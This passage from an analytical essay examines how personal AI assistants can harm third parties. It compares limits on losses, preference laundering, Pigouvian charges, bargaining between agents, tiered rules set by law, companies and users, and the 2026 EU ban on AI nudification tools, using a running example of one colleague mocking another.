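Limiting losses requires evidence about Cora, but laundering requires evidence about why Ann chose the image. She might get 3 from the wit and 2 from the humiliation, or all 5 from the drawing, with no wish to hurt anyone. In both cases she prefers the image by 2 and picks it equally often, so her reward model is identical. But laundering should remove the 2 she gets from the humiliation in the first case, which leaves a tie, and leave her preference unchanged in the second. Dworkin's white law-school applicant poses the same problem, since he could vote for segregation because he wants a place for himself or because he wants black students kept out.

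Observing more choices of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that we can't use behaviour to tell a sensible account of someone's aims from an absurd one that predicts the same behaviour, even if we favour simpler explanations. One absurd account is that people try to get as little as possible of what they want.

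The assistant might detect malice by showing Ann the same drawing twice, once with a note that Cora laughed at it and once with a note that it made her cry, and asking which version she would rather post. Since the drawing is the same, picking the one that made Cora cry would suggest malice. But Ann can guess the purpose of the question and give the kind answer. If she honestly picks the cruel version, the developer has a record of her cruelty, which she has good reason not to want. Users sometimes state their motive in the request, such as by asking for "something to humiliate Cora", but they can easily leave it out next time.

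Ann's motives may also change from day to day. Suppose she is angry with Cora on three days out of ten, and picks the mocking image on those days and the joke on the others. Her model will score the joke higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If she were angry on six days out of ten, it would score the image higher by 0.41. Neither score shows that she was ever angry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". Standard training combines its effects into a single score for each answer.

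Asking users what they endorse instead of what they enjoy could keep some malice out of the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would say they'd enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, without necessarily thinking it should, all things considered. Ann might likewise enjoy the mocking image but say she wouldn't stand by it the next morning. If her model learned from what she says she would stand by, she would be laundering her own preferences. This would work for users who regret their impulsive cruelty, but not for those who are cruel on principle.

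### Complaints, criticism and satire

A limit on losses avoids the problem of motives, but it blocks a lot of legitimate behaviour. Suppose Cora asks her assistant to draft a complaint about Ann. If the complaint succeeds, Ann is suspended and loses 3, while other colleagues are spared 5 in future mockery. A limit of 1 on any one person's loss would stop the assistant from writing it. A limit on the total loss would allow it, because people other than Cora gain 2 overall. But the limit on the total would also allow the mocking image with four onlookers, where people other than Ann gain 1 overall.

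In both cases one person loses and several others together gain slightly more, but the gains differ in kind, so laundering is useful here. If the developer excludes the onlookers' pleasure in Cora's humiliation, the image leaves other people worse off by 7 and fails, while the complaint still passes because its benefit is safety. Laundering may therefore be more useful in a personal model for counting third parties' gains than for editing what the user wants. The difficulty with motives remains, however, because some onlookers may just like the drawing.

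Even this combination would stop Cora's complaint if Ann were about to retire, since suspending Ann would then deter nobody. A developer would have to add a rule that some losses don't count, such as those that follow from a true complaint to someone with the authority to judge it.

Criticism needs a similar exception, because an honest bad review drives away a restaurant's customers and a cartoon can end a minister's career. Satire is especially difficult because readers often enjoy seeing its target humiliated. If the developer excludes that enjoyment from the reward model, a good cartoon has little measurable value beyond its wit, since its contribution to public debate is spread too thinly across readers to estimate.

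Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does instead of maximizing what a user wants. They suggest that it might refuse requests to "directly harm others" and try to dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger. The word "directly" helps with complaints, since a manager decides whether to suspend Ann, but it doesn't help with a cartoon. They also say that assistants shouldn't impose "unreasonable externalities", which correctly implies that some externalities are reasonable but doesn't specify which.

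### Harm without malice

Only one of the four ways that assistants harm third parties involves malice. The colleague who sends the five-page memo, the patient whose assistant books the last free appointment, and the reader who filters the news bear nobody ill will. The table shows the scope of each remedy.

| How the harm arises | Striking the user's malice | Shared penalty in the score | Limit on others' total loss | Limit on each person's loss |
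|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants it (mocking image) | Partly, because it leaves a tie | Yes, unless the user's taste outweighs it | Yes, unless enough onlookers gain | Yes |
| By-product (five-page memo) | No | Yes, if it takes account of who will read the memo | Yes | Yes |
| Rivalry (free appointment) | No | Only with information about other assistants | Only with a rule for taking turns | Only with a rule for taking turns |
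| Spread across everyone (news filters) | No | Yes, if someone estimates the total | Yes | No |

Harms that are by-products are the easiest case. A limit of 1 on the colleague's loss makes the assistant add the half-page summary, which cuts that loss from 3 to 0.5. The assistant needs to know that a busy colleague will read the memo, and a penalty on length alone wouldn't account for this.

News filters pass any limit on individual losses, because each filter causes every other person a loss of only 0.000003. Across a million people, those losses add up to about 3, so a limit of 1 on the total loss stops the filter. A developer would probably need both limits, since the individual limit catches harm concentrated on Cora and the total limit catches harm spread thinly over everyone.

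Neither a limit on individual losses nor a limit on the total net loss to others works well for rivalry. Suppose eleven patients want ten free appointments, and each has an assistant that may not make anyone else lose more than 1. If ten of the assistants book, the eleventh can book only by making one of the other patients miss out. So every assistant that expects the others to book holds back, and the clinic is empty. The patients need a rule about who goes first, such as medical urgency, and limits on each assistant can't supply one. In the market for flats, a limit on individual losses would do harm. When Ann's assistant outbids Dev's, Dev loses 200, so the limit would stop her from bidding. A limit on the total would let her bid, since the owner gains the 200 that Dev loses.

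### Striking the bystander's objection too

The limits above count other people's losses, and a developer has to decide whether those include Petra's disgust at Luke's story. If they do, her loss is 2 and a limit of 1 blocks the story. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method would count her disgust without anyone deciding that it should, because it estimates what people care about from their choices between a model's answers, and those choices can reflect nosy preferences as easily as self-regarding ones.

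Laundering can remove both Ann's malice and Petra's objection, but only Dworkin's wider rule excludes the objection. Harsanyi's narrow rule leaves it in because Petra feels no ill will towards Luke; she thinks the stories are wrong. A developer would therefore apply the narrow rule to the user's own preferences, to keep the kindness that protects third parties, and the wide rule when counting bystanders' losses, to keep their disapproval from governing the user. Chang's position supports this division, since a considerate user who wants her assistant to spare Cora is running her own life, while Petra wants to impose her reasons on Luke.

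This restores part of the case for personal models, because the separability proof applies again wherever assistants have no other effect on third parties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly conclude that where an AI system imposes little on others, little is lost when people who disagree each run their own.

A developer can misjudge a bystander's motives just as easily as a user's. Wrongly treating a real victim as a busybody is the more serious mistake, because the harm continues, whereas wrongly treating Ann's taste as malice gives her a slightly less funny image. Petra might object because she thinks stories like Luke's encourage men to harass women, and the developer would have to look into that claim before discarding her objection. Other objections are hard to discard even though they concern someone else. If a stranger asks for a joke image of a child who has died, the child can no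 longer lose anything, and the parents' distress is about what happens to someone else's picture. The wide rule would treat the parents like Petra, and a developer who finds that unacceptable has to count their grief as harm to their own lives.

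## Who sets the limits on personal models, and does that choice need aggregation again?

To set any limit that protects Cora, somebody has to decide how much harm Ann's assistant may do to other people, whether Petra's disgust counts as harm, and which exceptions to allow for complaints and satire. Ann and Cora would decide differently, but the same limit has to apply to both.

A government or a company could set the limits for everyone. Economists have also proposed charging people for the harm they cause, or letting them bargain with the people they would harm. Either approach, if it worked, would leave an authority with less to decide.

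### Law, company and user

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed a framework that sorts limits on personalized models by who sets them.

| Tier | Who sets it | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The law, with the model's developer obliged to build it in | Output that is very likely illegal | Terrorist content, threats of violence or sexual assault |
| Two | The model's developer, or a company that builds an application on the model | Whatever that company wants to forbid or require | A house style, several viewpoints on contentious topics |
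| Three | The user | Everything left over | A sarcastic tone |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. If the developer blocks bomb-making advice in tier one, a company that builds an app on the model can't allow it again, and neither can a user. If $L$ is the set of outputs that the law allows and $C$ is the set that the companies allow, Ann's assistant solves

$$\max_{y \,\in\, L \cap C} v_{\text{Ann}}(y).$$

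Her reward model ranks only the outputs that pass both filters.

Large developers already do roughly this. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, ranks the company's rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above the user's.

Kirk and colleagues call setting the limits "inherently a normative decision". They put whatever is already illegal in tier one but don't settle which tier other limits belong in. The image mocking Cora is probably legal in most countries, so a company would decide whether Ann can have it.

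Companies are badly placed to make that decision. Users who dislike how a company treats them can leave, which gives the company a reason to treat them well. Cora can't leave, because she isn't a customer of Ann's provider. Suppose one company refuses to make mocking images and a rival makes them. Ann switches to the rival and gets her image, Cora still loses 7, and the strict company loses a subscriber. Bad publicity gives companies some reason for restraint, but a limit that protects third parties will work much better if it binds every company. Even then, some people will escape it, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, anyone with enough skill and computing power can host their own version of an openly released model.

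### A limit that the European Union chose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a limit of this kind to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

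A company breaks the law if it markets a system designed to make such material, like apps that undress people in photos. It also does so if a general system foreseeably and repeatedly makes the material because the company hasn't built adequate safeguards or corrected misuse. Those safeguards have to account for foreseeable workarounds, so blaming "adversarial users", as X and xAI did in Canada, would probably not be enough.

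The ban rules out weighing the enjoyment of users or anyone else against the loss to the person depicted. Only that person can permit the image, so the protection is a right that its holder can waive, much as Gibbard and Chang proposed for Petra and Luke.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It is also taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so it is still uncertain how the authorities will treat difficult cases.

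The ban is a collective choice, but the vote doesn't show how many people wanted it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the result as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The same vote postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so members who wanted the ban but opposed the delay had to cast a single vote on both. The Greens/EFA group's *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools* claims that industry lobbying had endangered the ban during the negotiations.

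### Charging for harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a government can correct a spillover by charging whoever causes it. If the charge equals the harm, user $n$ pays this much for output $y$:

$$t_n(y) = -\sum_{i \ne n} e_{in}(y)$$

The user's assistant then looks for the output with the highest $v_n(y) - t_n(y)$, which is the user's own benefit plus the effects on everyone else. A socially aligned assistant would maximize the same quantity, but here the assistant needs to know only the charge, not anything about Cora. With a charge of 7 on the image, Ann's assistant makes the joke.

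Unlike a limit, a charge lets the harm go ahead if the user gains enough from it. If the image were worth 13 to Ann, she would pay the 7 and post it, and the total would be 6 instead of 3. Many people would object that nobody should be allowed to buy permission to humiliate a colleague. The objection is much weaker for long memos, because the sender may sometimes have a good reason to take up a reader's time.

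Charges can also help with rivalry, such as when Ann and Dev both want the last open appointment and a limit on each assistant couldn't settle who should get it. If the appointment is worth 2 to Ann and 9 to Dev, then at a price of 5 Ann would wait and Dev would book it, but only if Dev could afford it. Clinics often don't charge for appointments because the people who need them most may have the least money.

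An authority that charges for insults has to set the price itself, because nobody buys or sells insults and there is no market price to copy. If it asks Cora how much the image hurt her, she has a reason to exaggerate, especially if she receives the money. A standard price for each type of image avoids that problem but ignores differences between people. Suppose Ann would gain 2 from caricaturing either of two colleagues, one of whom would lose 1 and the other 20. A charge at the average, 10.5, stops both images, although the milder one would have raised the total from 3 to 4. A charge of 1 allows both, and the second colleague loses 20. To enforce a ban on cruel caricatures, somebody also has to judge which ones are cruel, but doesn't have to measure how cruel they are.

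Low charges can also backfire. In an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. Ann might see a small fee for mockery the same way.

A company that pays an EU fine still has to stop what it was fined for, so the fine isn't a charge for continuing. The fines also aren't closely tied to the harm. A €35 million fine would be less than €12 for each of the estimated 3 million sexualized images that Grok made. The 7% option could be far higher for a large company, but it is based on the company's income rather than the number of people harmed.

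### Letting assistants bargain

Bargaining over everyday spillovers is usually too much trouble, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure both sides keep to them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, argues that AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making contracts, though they could also congest markets. In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines personal agents negotiating over spillovers for people who would never have bothered to do it themselves. Cora's agent might learn that Ann's agent is about to make the mocking image and, within a second, offer a payment for the joke instead.

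But someone has to decide what Ann and Cora are each entitled to before their agents can bargain. Suppose Ann has a right to mock Cora, and the agents agree that Cora will pay her 4 not to. If Cora instead has a right not to be mocked, Ann would have to pay her at least 7 for permission that is worth only 2 to Ann, so they make no deal.

| | Ann | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has a right to mock, and Cora pays her 4 | 7 | −4 | 3 |
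| Cora has a right not to be mocked | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Coase's insight implies that, if bargaining costs nothing, the agents will settle on the joke under either rule. But each woman is 4 points better off under the rule that favours her. The agents can't choose between the rules by bargaining, because they need a rule in place before they can start.

Giving Ann the right to mock also rewards threats. Suppose another colleague, Zoe, dislikes mockery and values the image at 1 and the joke at 3. She would never make the image for its own sake, but if Cora can't tell, Zoe's agent can say it is considering one and collect 4. Cora would rather pay 4 than lose 7, so ten colleagues like Zoe could collect 40 from her. Easier negotiation makes this worse, since one agent could send the same demand to everybody in the company. Many countries treat demanding money to withhold a humiliating image as blackmail,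 and bargaining needs that fixed legal limit to work.

Fast agents still lack information about what the other side would accept. Suppose Ann has the right to mock, and Cora's agent estimates that Ann is equally likely to gain 2 or 6 from doing so. An offer of 6 always succeeds and costs Cora 6. An offer of 2 succeeds half the time, and otherwise Ann posts the image and Cora loses 7, so Cora's average loss is 4.5. Her agent therefore offers 2. Half the time Ann refuses, although a payment between 6 and 7 would have left both women better off.

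A standard price of 6.5 would work in this example, but only because a deal is certain to be worthwhile. If Ann might gain more than Cora loses, a deal is sometimes a mistake. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the two sides' valuations are private and may overlap like this, no voluntary procedure can find every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Agents that disclosed their users' true preferences could do better, but each agent could get its own user a better price by lying.

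News filters are even harder to bargain over. A million people would each have to contribute a tiny amount to persuade one user to switch off a filter, and every agent would do best to let the others pay. Bargaining suits spillovers that affect few people whose entitlements are already clear, as when two patients want to swap appointments. Krier doesn't expect bargaining to replace the law. He describes nested layers, with the law outermost, the rules of competing providers inside it and each user's preferences in the middle. These layers closely match Kirk and colleagues' tiers.

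### The regress argument

Personal models need limits that apply to everybody, and people disagree about those limits, so someone still has to combine conflicting preferences into one standard, which personal models were meant to spare developers from doing. Ann wants assistants to be able to make mocking images, and Cora wants a ban. A parliament or company that sides with either has aggregated their preferences, just as the developer of a shared model would. It could hold a vote, but people also disagree about who should vote and how to count the votes. Critics can therefore say that personalization moves the aggregation problem to the choice of limits without solving it.

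Somebody still has to aggregate people's preferences, but personal models make the task smaller. A shared model needs one policy for everyone on how long, blunt and cautious its answers are, and on whether it will mock people. With personal models, people who want blunt answers can have them and people who want caveats can have those, so a collective decision is needed only where one person's assistant affects somebody else.

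Some of the remaining decisions are also simpler. Suppose five citizens only have to settle $b$, the most harm that an assistant may do to other people, and they prefer limits of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 10. If each of them likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycle and the middle value of 1 beats any other. The citizens who wanted 0 and 10 still lose and have to live with the result.

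Disagreement about the voting procedure mostly ends when the decision reaches an institution that people already accept. Citizens whose side loses a vote in parliament usually obey the law anyway. Their acceptance doesn't make the procedure neutral, and it is little help to a company that sets one limit for users in a hundred countries.

### How much agreement a limit needs

Limits on harm may also attract more agreement than other rules about AI. Korinek and Balwit, who would have AI systems follow a partial social ordering, suggest that requiring near-universal rather than universal agreement would settle more questions. For example, society can prohibit active discrimination against minorities even if a small fraction of people disagree.

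A high standard of agreement also prevents the voting circles that troubled Arrow. Suppose society ranks A above B, B above C, and so on through $m$ options until the last one ranks above A. A person with a coherent ranking can agree with at most $m-1$ of these $m$ steps, so the average step has the support of at most a share $(m-1)/m$ of people. The circle therefore can't form if society accepts a step only when more than that share supports it. For three options the share is two-thirds, which is the majority behind each step in the example with three voters. If society requires 95% agreement, no circle can form among fewer than 20 options.

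A high standard leaves many questions unsettled, and leaving a question unsettled isn't neutral. If 90% of people want to ban cruel caricatures and the standard is 95%, there is no ban, and Ann posts hers. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two reasons why a question might have no agreed answer. People may agree that everyone should be free to choose, as with companies that compete by designing better products. Or the conflict may be unresolved, so that any choice the operator of an AI system makes will be contentious. Mockery seems to be the second kind, since Cora doesn't agree that Ann should be free to choose.

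According to Korinek and Balwit, rights are a common way to write down a partial ordering. A right settles a few questions firmly and leaves the rest to people's own choices. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and newer rights under EU data-protection law, such as the right to be forgotten. Rights therefore record agreement that already exists, at least in general terms, and cannot replace it where it is missing. For example, people who all accept both a right to dignity and a right to free expression can still disagree about whether a caricature is acceptable.

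A right does protect Cora in a way that a vote on each image might not. Most voters are not the target of a given image, and some will enjoy it, so a majority might let Ann post it. People who settle the rule in advance have more reason to protect the target, because they might be the target one day, though Goodin's caveat about permanent majorities applies here too.

### Asking the public

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested how much people agree on rules for a chatbot. In the experiment, called *Collective Constitutional AI*, they asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. Participants voted on Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote, and the organizers kept proposals that had broad support across the groups.

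About half of the ideas on the public's list matched Anthropic's own list of principles. The organizers then trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social characteristics. So people who disagree about a lot can write a usable set of common rules.

The groups split over two other proposals, so neither made the list. One would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This is close to what Cora and Ann disagree about, and it suggests that asking the public works better for rules most people already accept than for conflicts between one person's freedom and another's protection. The organizers also chose how to form the groups and how much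 support a proposal needed, which amounts to a voting rule that the participants didn't vote on.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. The company reported that participants largely agreed with the document and that it had changed some rules where they didn't. OpenAI decided which changes to adopt, so the public's role was advisory.

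### Disputes at the edge of the ban

When nearly everyone agrees about the worst outputs, people argue instead about where to draw the line. Agreement about the EU ban, for example, quickly breaks down because the law has to distinguish the forbidden images from similar ones.

| An assistant makes this without Cora's consent | Does the EU ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude image of her | Yes |
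| A cartoon of her naked | No, because the ban excludes cartoonish depictions |
| A realistic image of her in underwear | Not if it shows no intimate parts or sexual activity |
| A mocking caption on an existing nude photo | No, because it doesn't increase her exposure |
| A mocking image with no sexual content | No |

Other laws may cover some of these cases, but the ban itself would not help Cora with the image that Ann first wanted. Its limits are deliberate, as the European Union justifies the ban as an interference with free expression that lawmakers "closely tailored" to protect other people's rights. The ban may not even cover the pictures that revived the debate. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports that sexualized deepfakes returned to the headlines after AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie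 circulated online.

Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* also summarizes several disputes about who has to prove what. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, argues that requiring victims to be identifiable makes protection harder to get. The researcher Silvia Semenzin points out that cultures differ over what counts as intimate, and wants whoever makes or shares an image to prove consent. The regulation partly does this for systems designed to make intimate images, which should be able to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. But if a general chatbot puts someone's face on another body, that person still has to discover the image and complain.

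Companies and their critics disagree about how much developers should be responsible for. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued during the negotiations that providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse their systems or bypass the safeguards. The final text partly adopts this position. It requires reasonable measures rather than perfect ones, but it also requires providers to respond to reports of misuse. What counts as reasonable will depend on the guidelines and the courts, and will probably change as safeguards improve.

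The ban may not apply to Ann. It prohibits use only by a "deployer" who sets out to make the forbidden material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If Ann made a sexual image of Cora at home, the ban would probably bind the company behind her assistant, while any case against Ann would depend on criminal or privacy law. This exemption may matter less to third parties than it seems, because one company's safeguards can stop thousands of users from making such images. It matters more if Ann runs an openly released model on her own computer and has removed its safeguards.
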